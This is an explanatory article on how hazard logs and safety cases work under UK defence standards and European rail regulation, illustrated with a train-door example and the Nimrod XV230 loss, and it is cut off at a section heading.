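# Hazard logs in UK defence and rail safety, and their use as a model for AI

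## What a hazard log is and which rules require one

A hazard log is engineers' running record of the ways a system could hurt people, the protections against each one, and whether those protections are in place yet. Firms that supply equipment to the British armed forces must keep one under their contracts. Railway companies in Britain and the European Union must by law keep one, called a "hazard record", when they make a significant change to the railway.

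The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which engineers usually call Def Stan 00-056, defines a hazard log as a "continually updated record" of a system's hazards, accident sequences and accidents, along with information on how people are managing the risk of each. People use some of these terms interchangeably in ordinary speech, but the example of a train door shows how they differ.

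Suppose a short circuit in a train's door controller opens the doors on the side away from the platform, and a passenger leaning on one falls to the track and breaks a leg. The short circuit is a cause. The open doors are the hazard, a state of the train in which somebody could get hurt but nobody has been yet. The passenger's fall and injury are the accident, and the whole chain of events is the accident sequence. A control is anything that makes the hazard or the accident less likely or less severe. An interlock that releases only the platform-side doors acts on the hazard, while an alarm that stops trains on the neighbouring track acts later, protecting a passenger who has already fallen.

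The *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook Volume 2* (Abbott Risk Consulting, 2022), written for railway projects, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. Random failures, such as a light bulb burning out, happen at a predictable rate, though no one can predict exactly when the next will occur. Systematic failures come from an existing fault and recur whenever the same circumstances do, until the fault is removed. All software failures are systematic, so an engineer can estimate fairly well how often the door wire will short, but will find it much harder to estimate how often a bug in the door software will cause a failure.

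The defence and rail definitions of "hazard" differ slightly. European rail law defines it as "a condition that could lead to an accident". The ministry's definition also includes items, events and activities with the potential to cause harm, so a fuel tank might count as a hazard merely by being there, although a note in brackets narrows the meaning towards an intermediate state. The narrower sense is more useful in a log because it picks out conditions that a control can prevent, such as a leak from the tank, rather than ordinary parts of the vehicle, such as the tank itself.

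A hazard log covers accidents that "could conceivably happen", as the Ministry of Defence puts it in *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), its procedure for running one. A new design of train should therefore have an entry for wrong-side door opening before anyone has built the train. People sometimes mistake the log for an incident database, which records only past incidents. The ministry does want the log updated whenever a relevant incident occurs, perhaps during testing, but also whenever someone identifies a new hazard or learns more about an old one. It notes that some people find the name "hazard log" misleading, since the log also holds accidents, controls and the reasons for accepting risks.

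A general project risk register is also separate from a hazard log, because it covers cost and delay. The log would record the wrong-side opening that the interlock is supposed to prevent, and the register would record the six months' delay if the firm making the interlock went bankrupt. Abbott Risk Consulting's handbook covers only the risk of harming people, not commercial damage, and Def Stan 00-056 covers reliability or the environment only where a risk to life results.

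### Risk, ALARP and the safety case

The ministry defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. A door that pinches fingers every month and a door that might kill somebody once in a century both deserve attention, but an assessment based on only likelihood or only severity would miss one of them.

In Britain, the standard for how far to reduce a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Ministry of Defence sorts risks into three bands, following guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. An intolerable risk must be reduced whatever the cost. A broadly acceptable risk needs little more than adherence to current codes and good practice, provided no group or individual bears a relatively high risk. For a risk in the middle band, people must follow good practice and then keep adding measures until the next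 one would cost grossly more than its benefit, so a measure that costs only somewhat more than its benefit is still required. Railway documents tend to use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means essentially the same thing.

Only an accountable person, someone with the authority to take executive decisions about safety, can judge a defence risk to be ALARP and tolerable. A contractor cannot make that judgement alone.

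The safety case is the document, or more often the set of documents, that argues the system is safe. The ministry calls it a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A train may have a sound safety case for one line but none for another that has curved platforms. The hazard log supplies much of the material for the argument.

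### Defence: a standard that contracts make binding

The ministry has been revising its safety standard for more than thirty years. It published an interim first issue on 5 April 1991 and replaced it with Issue 2 in December 1996 (Ministry of Defence, 1996). Issue 3, also interim, followed in December 2004. Issue 4 clarified the text and dropped the interim label (Ministry of Defence, 2007). DE&S told the ministry's procurement staff about Issue 6 in its bulletin *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), and Issue 7 followed two years later (Ministry of Defence, 2017). Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023, appears to be the latest edition, and a reseller of the standard lists it as such.

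Clause 9.2 of Issue 8 contains the duty to keep a log. A contractor has to:

- keep the status of the control of every hazard visible throughout the contract;
- implement a hazard log;
- deliver hazard log reports, which are periodic statements of the log's status, as its safety management plan provides;
- update the log so that it accurately reflects the current state of the analysis and the design.

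Issue 8 also changed "should" to "shall" across the requirements. The Ministry of Defence says it did this to avoid commercial ambiguity. In the standard, "should" marks a recommendation, and "shall" marks a requirement that a contractor may depart from only by agreement.

The ministry wrote Def Stan 00-056 for its own contracts. It is not legislation, and it binds a company when a contract incorporates it. The two sides can tailor the standard by agreeing in a compliance matrix which clauses apply. They might drop the design clauses, for example, when the ministry is buying only a service. They could in principle tailor clause 9.2 as well, so whether a particular supplier owes the ministry a log depends on the contract. The requirements apply equally to commercial off-the-shelf products. A contractor that has worked to another standard must show that that standard's requirements are equivalent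 and make up any shortfall. Compliance with Def Stan 00-056 gives no protection from health and safety law.

Issue 8 already makes some allowance for machine learning. Contractors normally have to trace every safety requirement back to its source and forward to the evidence that the system meets it. The ministry warns that losing this traceability can seriously undermine the log, but accepts that it may be impossible to trace a requirement into the software of a system that contains machine learning. The contractor then has to provide "alternative arguments" to keep the log valid. Issue 8 leaves it fairly open what would count as a good enough argument.

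Two further documents explain how to comply. Part 2 of the standard, which the Ministry of Defence published on the same day as Issue 8, is guidance. SMP11 is a procedure in the ministry's safety management system for acquisition projects, and its current version took effect in June 2022. It repeats the Def Stan definition and says that projects should start the log at the earliest stage, hold a single log that everyone with a genuine need can consult, review it regularly, and keep it as a historical record after the project ends. SMP11 does not have the force of law, but it warns that lawyers could refer to the log in court.

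### Rail: handbooks, European standards and a regulation

British railway engineers had guidance on this subject before the present law. In 2007 the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the British rail industry's standards body, published the fourth issue of *Engineering Safety Management (The Yellow Book) Fundamentals and Guidance*, a handbook for people introducing engineering changes to the railway. RSSB withdrew it on 1 January 2012. Its successor is a handbook from Abbott Risk Consulting, which acknowledges a debt to the Yellow Book's contributors and had help from people at London Underground, Hong Kong's MTR and Sydney Trains, among others. The new handbook includes guidance on maintaining a hazard log. According to its introduction, nothing in it is prescriptive and other effective methods exist.

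CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, publishes two standards that have more authority. EN 50126 sets out the safety life cycle of a railway system, from first concept to decommissioning, with a hazard log kept throughout. EN 50129 covers safety cases for electronic signalling. Both bind a company when a contract or another rule requires them, but they are not law in themselves.

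The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets up a "common safety method" for assessing risk. It replaced a 2009 regulation and has applied since May 2015. Its obligations fall mainly on the proposer, the organisation that wants to change the railway. The proposer might be a train operator, the track manager or a firm in charge of maintaining vehicles.

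The proposer first decides whether a technical, operational or organisational change affects safety and, if it does, whether the change is significant. If either answer is no, the regulation requires only that the proposer keep a record of how it reached that answer. If both are yes, the proposer must follow the full process, which includes a hazard record and an independent assessment. *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, gives the example of replacing fixed marker signals beside the track with signalling displayed in the driver's cab. One weakness is that the company that would have to carry out the full process also decides whether it is required. According to the guidance, the independent assessor checks how the proposer applied the process and the results, but not the decision on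 significance.

Once the process starts, the proposer must enter every hazard it identifies in the log. This includes hazards whose risk is too small to need further analysis, but the proposer must justify classifying them that way. For the rest, it can show that the risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already proven in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

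A 2015 amendment added numerical limits to part of the third route, for failures of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, one unit would fail on average once in about 114,000 years of continuous operation, and a thousand units would together produce a failure about every 114 years. The wrong-side door opening would probably fall under the 10⁻⁷ limit. The proposer must also control systematic faults through suitable safety and quality processes, because a low rate of random failure does not show that the software is correct.

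The defence and rail definitions overlap without being the same.

| | Def Stan 00-056, repeated in SMP11 (Ministry of Defence) | Regulation 402/2013 (European Commission) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Hazard log | Hazard record |
| What it lists | Hazards, accident sequences and accidents | Hazards and their origin |
| What it holds on each hazard | Information documenting risk management | The related safety measures |
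| Who must act | Not in the definition | The organisation that has to manage the hazard |
| Updating | Continual | Not in the definition |
| Standing | Contract term; SMP11 is a ministry procedure | Law |

Defence and rail differ less over updating in practice than the table suggests. The Office of Rail and Road expects a proposer to revise the record when another significant change affects the system, when a new hazard or new accident data come to light, or when assumptions about the system change. Once the change is in place, the company running the system takes the record into its own safety management system, where the regulator may inspect it. The two regimes differ in their starting point, since a defence log begins with a system being bought, while a rail record begins with a change to a railway that is usually already running.

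The government kept the regulation in domestic law after Britain left the EU, with corrections in 2019. The definition of a hazard record in the current European Commission text for Great Britain is identical to the original. The practical differences concern assessors. British and EU assessment bodies no longer recognise each other's reports, and British proposers can no longer choose relaxed criteria for the assessment. Everyone making a significant change must now appoint an independent assessment body, which may be in-house if it is separate from the project.

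The duty covers only the mainline railway. Metros, trams and heritage lines are exempt once the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has put them on its approved list, as are private freight lines that serve only their owner. ORR's *Managing safety when investing in the rail network* says that people making smaller changes, or changes away from the mainline, must still carry out and record a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. This general duty under British safety law does not specifically require a hazard record. ORR still strongly recommends the regulation's risk management process for smaller changes that affect safety, but a proposer who uses it voluntarily can leave out some elements, such as the independent assessment.

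In 2025 the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reviewed the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations, the domestic rules that surround the common safety method, and found that they were working well. One of the follow-up tasks listed in *Impact of ROGS* is to produce new guidance by the end of 2026 on how the existing duties apply to digital technology, including AI. The common safety method regulation may also change. In April 2026, RSSB noted in the catalogue entry for its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) that it would review that guidance towards the end of the year, after an updated regulation is released.

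## What an entry records and who owns it

A hazard log can be a paper file, a spreadsheet or a purpose-built database. In SMP11, the Ministry of Defence suggests five parts: an introduction, accident data, hazard data, a statement of risk classification and a journal. Project teams at DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, must use a database called eCassandra or show that their alternative holds the same level of detail.

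The log's introduction gives the background needed to understand the entries. It describes the system and its scope of use, refers to the safety requirements, and sets out the procedure for managing the log. It also includes the scales for severity and probability, with numerical equivalents, so that two engineers who both write "remote" mean the same thing.

The accident data comes next. Each accident has a reference number, a short description, a severity category, a target maximum frequency, and a list of the hazards and accident sequences that could cause it.

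The ministry expects each description in the hazard data to name the functions or components involved and the state they are in. For example, "doors on the side away from the platform open while the train is standing in a station" is specific enough, but "door fault" is too vague. The rest of the entry covers whether the risk still needs reducing, the possible ways to reduce it, the action chosen, and a reference to any design document that changed as a result. If the team decides to do nothing, it has to record why. The ministry divides the entry's probability target into a random and a systematic part, but the entry includes a predicted probability only for the random part, presumably because systematic failures are hard to estimate.

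The statement of risk classification is a brief, standalone summary of the system's current risk. The journal contains the date the log began, the entries made since, and references to analyses and safety committee minutes, so an auditor can later work out what people decided and when.

None of the five parts is for controls, and the hazard data has no field for an owner. Controls appear only as the "action to reduce risk" on each hazard. But elsewhere in SMP11, the ministry expects hazard log reports to match controls to hazards and accidents, and to separate existing controls from planned ones. A team that copied the five-part structure literally would struggle to produce such a report. Abbott Risk Consulting's railway handbook has a more practical list of fields, which includes the controls agreed for each hazard, whether the team has implemented and validated each one, and the names of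 the people or organisations responsible for any outstanding action.

### Why the links run many-to-many

The simplest log would be a table with one row per hazard. Molloy (2014), in *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Hazard Record*, sets out such a table for Ireland's rail regulator. Its columns include the hazard's identifier, origin, consequence, risk, safety measures, status and evidence. A project may list several consequences for a hazard, but it need only list the one with the highest risk.

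Using one row per hazard works well on a small project but becomes awkward when hazards share accidents and controls. If train doors open on the wrong side, a passenger could fall onto the track and might then be hit by a train on the neighbouring line. A passenger could also fall if the doors open while the train is moving. The same interlock might protect against both hazards. If it is listed separately in two rows and an engineer finds that it is faulty, they have to correct both, and any row they miss will show a hazard as controlled when it is not.

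A database with many-to-many links holds the interlock once and connects it to every hazard and accident it affects. In its guidance on Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence also expects reports to link causes, which helps to reveal any cause that could defeat several controls at once. However, a linked log is harder to reorganise. SMP11 warns that if people enter poorly defined hazards, the need to keep a clear audit trail can make the records very difficult to restructure later. The ministry therefore wants projects to agree the structure before anyone enters data.

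### The train-door entry from start to finish

Suppose a train operator wants to replace the door controls on a fleet of 40 trains already in service. At a workshop, drivers and engineers identify wrong-side door opening as a hazard, and it goes into the log with a reference number and a note of where it came from.

The team then works out the accident sequence. A driver presses the wrong button or a wire shorts, the doors open on the wrong side, and a passenger falls out and dies. Across the fleet, doors open on the wrong side twice a year. Each time, there is a 0.05 chance that somebody falls, and a fall has a 0.2 chance of being fatal. The expected number of deaths is therefore 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

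The next step is to choose controls. *Engineering Safety Management Hazard Management Procedure* (Sutherland and James, 2016), written for Crossrail, the project that built the Elizabeth line across London, lists them in order of preference. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then minimise the risk by design, then add safety devices, then isolate people from the danger. Warning devices, procedures and training, protective equipment and warning signs follow in that order. Designers generally move down the list only after showing that the option above is not possible.

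Eliminating wrong-side opening would require a train with doors on only one side, which would be useless on a line with platforms on both sides. An interlock is a safety device, so it ranks above a procedure that tells drivers to check which side the platform is on. If the interlock cuts wrong-side openings by a factor of 50, the figures change as follows.

| Illustrative figure | Without interlock | With interlock |
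|---|---|---|
| Wrong-side openings a year | 2 | 0.04 |
| Falls a year | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Deaths a year | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Average time between deaths | 50 years | 2,500 years |

The log should include both columns, because a reviewer needs to see how much of the safety depends on the interlock. It should also include non-fatal falls, perhaps as a separate accident with a lower severity, because four falls in five are not fatal and those passengers may still break bones.

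Many projects also classify the risk with a matrix of frequency against severity. On Crossrail's matrix, a single death every 50 years is intolerable. One every 2,500 years is tolerable, so the contractor still has to show that the risk is ALARP. The result depends on which frequency the engineer enters. With the interlock, the doors open on the wrong side once every 25 years. If the engineer pairs that figure with a death, the risk is still intolerable, even though only one opening in a hundred kills someone. Sutherland and James ask for the frequency of "a hazardous event", which could mean the opening or the death. Molloy avoids the problem by defining likelihood as the likelihood of the consequence.

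The fiftyfold reduction also assumes that the interlock's data file gives the correct side for each platform. If the file is wrong for one station, the interlock will release the wrong doors at every stop there and hold the correct ones shut. The log therefore needs to record this assumption, and somebody has to be responsible for making sure the data is correct.

### When people have to update the log

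The log needs updating after an incident, when there is a new hazard or new information, and, under the Ministry of Defence's SMP11, when a safety document is created or reissued. A new hazard may emerge from formal analysis or from a change to the design, a procedure or the operating environment. A change in the operating environment is probably the easiest of these to miss. If builders move a platform from the left of the track to the right, the interlock's data becomes wrong even though the train hasn't changed.

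Abbott Risk Consulting adds that a project should update the log when somebody assigns, completes, cancels or transfers an action, and when the team agrees, implements or validates a control. Without these updates, the log might describe a hazard accurately but be wrong about whether anyone had dealt with it.

European rail law requires a proposer to reassess the risk if, while demonstrating that the system meets its safety requirements, the proposer discovers a new hazard or finds that a safety measure is inadequate. The proposer must also enter any new hazard in the record.

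These triggers all depend on someone noticing the event and reporting it. Projects can catch unreported changes by reviewing the log regularly.

### Who owns what in defence

Under SMP11, only the hazard log administrator can add, edit or close entries. Everyone else has read-only access. The administrator answers to the main contractor's project safety engineer or to the ministry's safety manager. Restricting access protects the log from careless or self-serving edits, but it also means that every update depends on one person. If the train supplier fits the interlock in March and does not tell the administrator, the log will still list the work as planned when someone checks it in June.

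Administering the log does not make someone responsible for its hazards. According to the Ministry of Defence, a hazard usually has several controls of different types, so there is "no single hazard 'owner'" apart from the person with overall delegated authority for the project. Each control has its own owner. For example, the main contractor might own a design change, the training authority a topic in the maintenance course, and the user an operating procedure.

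There is also a reasonable case for a single owner, because three organisations could each do their part properly while nobody checks whether the parts together are enough. Molloy gives each hazard a "risk owner", a project participant responsible for managing the risk. However, a train supplier named as risk owner could not order the operator to retrain its drivers. In the ministry's arrangement, the delegated authority and the safety committee, which regularly reviews outstanding issues, are responsible for checking that the parts together are enough.

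A hazard log can list an organisation as responsible for an action that the organisation does not know about. Abbott Risk Consulting advises projects to make sure that anyone listed as responsible for an action knows about it and accepts it.

The organisation that runs the log can also change. The main contractor might run it during development and the Ministry of Defence's own team once the equipment is in service, or a third party might run it for them. A contractor that supplies only part of a system may not run the overall log, in which case the ministry requires it to supply hazard information to whoever does. The ministry cautions that a report on one part may leave out some of the system's accidents, so the report's risk classification may be only a lower bound on the risk of the whole system.

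When a project finds a hazard that is another project's responsibility, SMP11 tells it to pass the information to the person with delegated authority there and to record that it has done so. SMP11 does not require the recipient to accept the hazard. This seems a weakness, because each project could believe that the other is dealing with it.

### Who owns what on the railway

The European Commission's regulation is stricter about transfers. Section 4 of its first annex makes the proposer keep the hazard record until it accepts the change or the independent assessor delivers its report. The company running the system then takes over the record. The record must clearly identify the "actor(s)" in charge of controlling each hazard. This wording allows several organisations per hazard, although the regulation's definition of a hazard record mentions only one.

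The proposer decides who will meet each safety requirement, with the agreement of the organisations concerned. It cannot give an organisation a requirement beyond that organisation's responsibility and control. When one organisation cannot control a hazard alone, it must tell another relevant organisation so they can find a solution together. The hazard counts as controlled in the first organisation's record only when the other has evaluated the risk for itself, rather than simply accepting it, and everyone concerned has agreed the solution. If the organisations cannot agree, the proposer has to find a solution.

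In the door example, the operator is the proposer. It assigns the interlock to the train supplier and keeps the door procedure. Neither company controls the platform data, so the operator asks the infrastructure manager to take responsibility for it. Halfway through the project, the log might contain the following.

| Control | Owner | What the log holds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Train supplier | Design reference, expected fiftyfold reduction, links to test reports | Fitted to 12 of 40 trains |
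| Door procedure | Train operator | Text of the procedure, training records, rule for running with the interlock out of use | Written, but half the drivers are untrained |
| Platform data | Infrastructure manager | Platform side at every station, date of last survey, agreement to report changes | Survey complete, agreement unsigned |

The numbers here depend heavily on whether controls are completed or only planned. If all 40 trains run equally often, fitting the interlock to 12 of them gives about 0.014 deaths a year. That is much closer to the original 0.02 than to the 0.0004 the operator hopes to reach. The calculation excludes any benefit from the door procedure, which is mainly for days when the interlock is out of use.

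The agreement is also unsigned, so the operator cannot treat the hazard as controlled until the infrastructure manager has evaluated the risk of incorrect data and everyone has agreed what to do about it. If the infrastructure manager refused, the operator could not simply make the supplier responsible for records the supplier does not control. It might instead pay the supplier to fit sensors that detect the platform directly.

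The regulation also covers controls that turn out to be faulty. If the supplier discovers that the data is wrong for one station, for example, it has to notify the operator, which informs the infrastructure manager. The infrastructure manager must then inform everyone affected, including the users of any other existing system it knows to rely on the same data. A second operator with similar trains could therefore learn of the error before the doors on its trains open on the wrong side.

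### Crossrail: many contractors, one record

Crossrail had many contractors designing and building different parts of the railway, and it wanted all their operational and maintenance hazards in one database, the Project Wide Hazard Record. Sutherland and James describe the procedure contractors were supposed to follow, but their description is not evidence that every contractor followed it.

Crossrail let contractors enter and update their own hazards instead of limiting editing to one administrator. Contractors could not delete anything, a journal recorded every change, and all approved users could see the whole record. Contractors could request a change of status, such as closure, but needed approval from a hazard review panel or from Crossrail's system safety team, which was independent of the people producing the work. This probably suits a large project better than SMP11's arrangement,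 because the people who know most about a hazard can write about it directly but cannot close it themselves.

Each entry started with the status "New". The safety team then checked that it was a valid hazard and marked it "Open", or marked it "Duplicated" and added the matching entry's reference. Duplicates are hard to avoid when several contractors working on the same station look for hazards separately.

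The procedure assigned each hazard to whichever party was best able to control it, which was not always the contractor that had found it. If another contractor agreed to take a hazard, the safety team marked the original entry "Transferred" and noted its new owner. The team then opened a new entry for the recipient that recorded where the hazard came from, so anyone reading either entry could find the other. A contractor could also transfer a single control and keep the rest of the hazard, as the operator in the door example does with the platform data.

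Some hazards needed action from the organisations that would run or maintain the railway after the contractors left. For these, the contractor prepared manuals, procedures or training. If the review panel accepted them, the hazard moved to a Safety Issues File, where the safety team tracked it in consultation with the future operator. The panel could also send the hazard back for more design work, and its decisions were binding on the contractors. If the panel had lacked this power, a designer could have saved money by leaving a problem for drivers and station staff to manage.

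Abbott Risk Consulting gives similar advice about conditions that a designer places on how others use or maintain a system. A condition should stay open until the recipient confirms that they understand it and accept responsibility for it. A designer who cannot reach the right person should pass the condition to somebody who can assign it, so that responsibility for it is never lost.

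## Closing an entry and using the log in a safety case

In SMP11, the Ministry of Defence recommends keeping a hazard open, and its ALARP argument provisional, even after every control has an owner, until someone has confirmed that all the actions to reduce the risk are satisfactorily complete. One of those actions might be writing an operating procedure, which may happen long after the designers first identify the hazard. The train-door entry would therefore stay open if half the drivers were still untrained, even if all 40 trains had interlocks.

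Once the work is complete, the log administrator records the closure, with a reference to the evidence and the reasons for judging the risk ALARP. Nobody deletes the entry. If a hazard turns out to be irrelevant, the administrator closes its entry, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records the justification. "Not considered credible" is probably the riskier label, because it rests on a judgement about likelihood that could be wrong. An engineer who doubts that judgement years later can find the entry and read the reasoning.

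Nobody should put equipment into service, or even on trial, before the risks have been formally declared ALARP. SMP11 lets the military "exceptionally" declare a risk ALARP while controls are still outstanding, provided it has followed strict guidelines, which the closure rules don't specify. There is a reasonable case for some exception, since troops may be in more danger without a new vehicle than with an unfinished one. But it means that a reader who sees "ALARP" in a log has to check whether each control is in place.

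### Three ways to accept a risk on the railway

Under European rail law, the proposer first shows that the risk would be acceptable if the system met certain safety requirements, and then shows that the system meets them. The European Commission's regulation allows three methods for the first step, and a proposer can use different methods for different hazards.

The first route is to follow a code of practice. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway industry, or the proposer must justify it to the independent assessor. If the code fully covers the hazard, the proposer need not analyse the risk further, and the code's provisions go into the hazard record as safety requirements. For example, an operator replacing door controls might follow an established standard for train doors.

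A proposer can also compare the system with a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use. The two must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar conditions. The reference system must also be good enough to win approval today, so an operator could not justify new door controls by pointing to a 1970s fleet with no fatalities if its design would not win approval now. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe or use another method to show that the risk is acceptable.

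The third route is to estimate the risk explicitly, as in the calculation of deaths per year for the train doors. It suits new designs, which may have no code or comparable system, but it depends on how good the estimates are.

The proposer must then show that the finished system meets the requirements. The independent assessor delivers a report on the process and the results but has no veto. The proposer decides how to respond to its conclusions, but must justify any disagreement in writing. Finally, the proposer declares in writing that all identified hazards and their risks are controlled to an acceptable level, though this declaration cannot cover hazards that nobody identified.

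### Limits on use

Some systems are safe only if people use them in a certain way. The Ministry of Defence's *12. Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the companion procedure to SMP11, calls such limits on use "caveats" when a project passes a milestone with some safety information still missing. The person with delegated authority has to consider how to tell those who need to know about a limit and how to make sure they comply. That person should also ask whether the limit creates new hazards or interacts badly with other limits.

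For example, an operator might open only the front two coaches at a station where nobody has checked the platform data. Passengers would then crowd towards those coaches, which is itself a hazard, and drivers would need to know which stations the rule covered. The ministry also wants projects to plan how they will remove a caveat through reviews and the normal approvals process.

Other limits are permanent. An operator that accepts one from a designer has to observe it for as long as it applies. Few drivers will read the hazard log, so the limit also needs to appear in manuals and training.

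### From the log to the safety case

The same Ministry of Defence procedure, often called SMP12, lists the minimum evidence a safety case should provide. This includes evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, that those requirements came from a thorough analysis, and that engineers can trace derived requirements in both directions, much as in Def Stan 00-056.

An engineer should be able to trace the hazard "doors open on the wrong side" forward to the requirement that the interlock release only the platform-side doors, and then to the test report showing that it does. If there is no requirement, nobody has dealt with the hazard. Tracing backward from the design to the hazard matters when somebody wants to change the system. A programmer who finds a half-second delay in the door software might remove it to save time, unless the records connect it to the hazard it controls.

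Under SMP11, projects should embed the supporting documents in the log or cross-reference them clearly. Where resources allow, these documents should include reports of defects, breakdowns and accidents in service. Because the log keeps changing, reviewers work from dated hazard log reports. The project's safety committee might get a summary and the independent safety auditor a detailed version. Auditors and regulators can also inspect the log itself. A dated report lets them find out later what the committee knew when it approved a trial, which a live database might not show.

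The log records the status of each hazard, but only the safety case contains the argument that the whole system is safe. That argument has to show why the list of hazards is likely to be complete and why the evidence is credible, and it has to address risks in combination. *RA 1205*, issued by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, requires safety cases for aircraft on the grounds that a simple risk assessment will not capture cumulative and interrelated risks.

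The train-door figures show how risks add up. With the interlock, wrong-side opening kills someone once in 2,500 years. Fifty hazards at that rate would together kill someone about every 50 years, a rate that was intolerable for the door hazard alone. The total risk could therefore be too high even if every entry were correctly closed.

In SMP11, the Ministry of Defence blurs this distinction somewhat by saying that the log should be the "primary source" of the logical arguments for putting a system into service. A log can hold the reasons for each decision, but somebody still has to put them together.

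### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. His inquiry had no statutory powers and sat on Ministry of Defence premises with some ministry staff. But Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry's people by name, which leaves little doubt about his independence.

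The fire started in a compartment next to a fuel tank, where a duct carried very hot air from the engines. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the compartment. The second most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that quite possibly nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. The danger came from how close together they were, so a search for components that might fail could easily have missed it.

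The ministry had made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002, and three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, which explains how the unfinished entries got past all three organisations.

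BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. An open entry is acceptable in itself, because the next person can see that work remains. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

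The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding risks itself and changed H73 from "Open" to "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate and unrealistic. The wrong classification was worse than the accurate "Open" because it gave later readers no reason to look again. According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault.

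Some of the safety case's statements about the aircraft were simply false, as the Military Aviation Authority describes.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning |
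| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The operational fleet had about one coupling leak a fortnight by 2006 |

An aircraft flying day and night would take about 114 years to reach a million hours. The maintainers who repaired the leaks could have corrected that figure, and any crew could have corrected the claim about the duct, but BAE Systems didn't get adequate input from either. Few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, knew that the safety case existed. The complete version was available from a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

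The safety case also missed the route by which fuel probably reached the duct, although earlier incidents had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. No rule for closing entries would have caught this omission, because the log had no entry for that hazard. Proper work on H73 might still have prevented the fire, because the same duct was the ignition source wherever the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave went further and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

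He thought the underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This looks like the railway's reference-system route without its conditions, as nobody asked whether the design would still be approved. The assumption partly survives in the ministry's current SMP12 procedure, which says that for equipment already in service without a safety case, people should already have identified most hazards, and "most likely all" of them. SMP12 still requires an appraisal, including a review of accident and defect records, where the Nimrod's fuel leaks would have appeared.

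### Kelly's warning about the hazard log

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a related problem in his 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?". He warned about safety cases that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply direct the reader to the hazard log for proof, when the real argument is less straightforward. Haddon-Cave (2017) summarised and recommended the article in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

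The log may show only that somebody changed each status to "closed". To find out whether the mitigation is acceptable, a reader would have to judge the evidence in each entry, although the safety case was supposed to provide that assessment. The Military Aviation Authority adds that a neat claim of this kind can discourage people from examining the hazards further. The mistaken belief that the Nimrod had a fire suppression system may have had this effect, since a fire hazard seems much less urgent if something will put the fire out.

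There is still a good reason for safety cases to refer to other documents. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, thought safety cases were becoming bureaucratic. He did not want them to set out how every individual risk was controlled, and was content for them to describe the methods and where to find the details. This is compatible with Kelly's warning if the safety case itself contains the argument about the few hazards that could destroy the aircraft or derail the train, and the minor ones are left to the log.

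Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader could not easily find the hazards that mattered. They also described ageing aircraft as they were originally designed, ignoring wear, and were then left on shelves, where they were no use for tracking hazards. He criticised auditors for checking the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Cullen, saying that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

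### The "risk case" and the ministry's response

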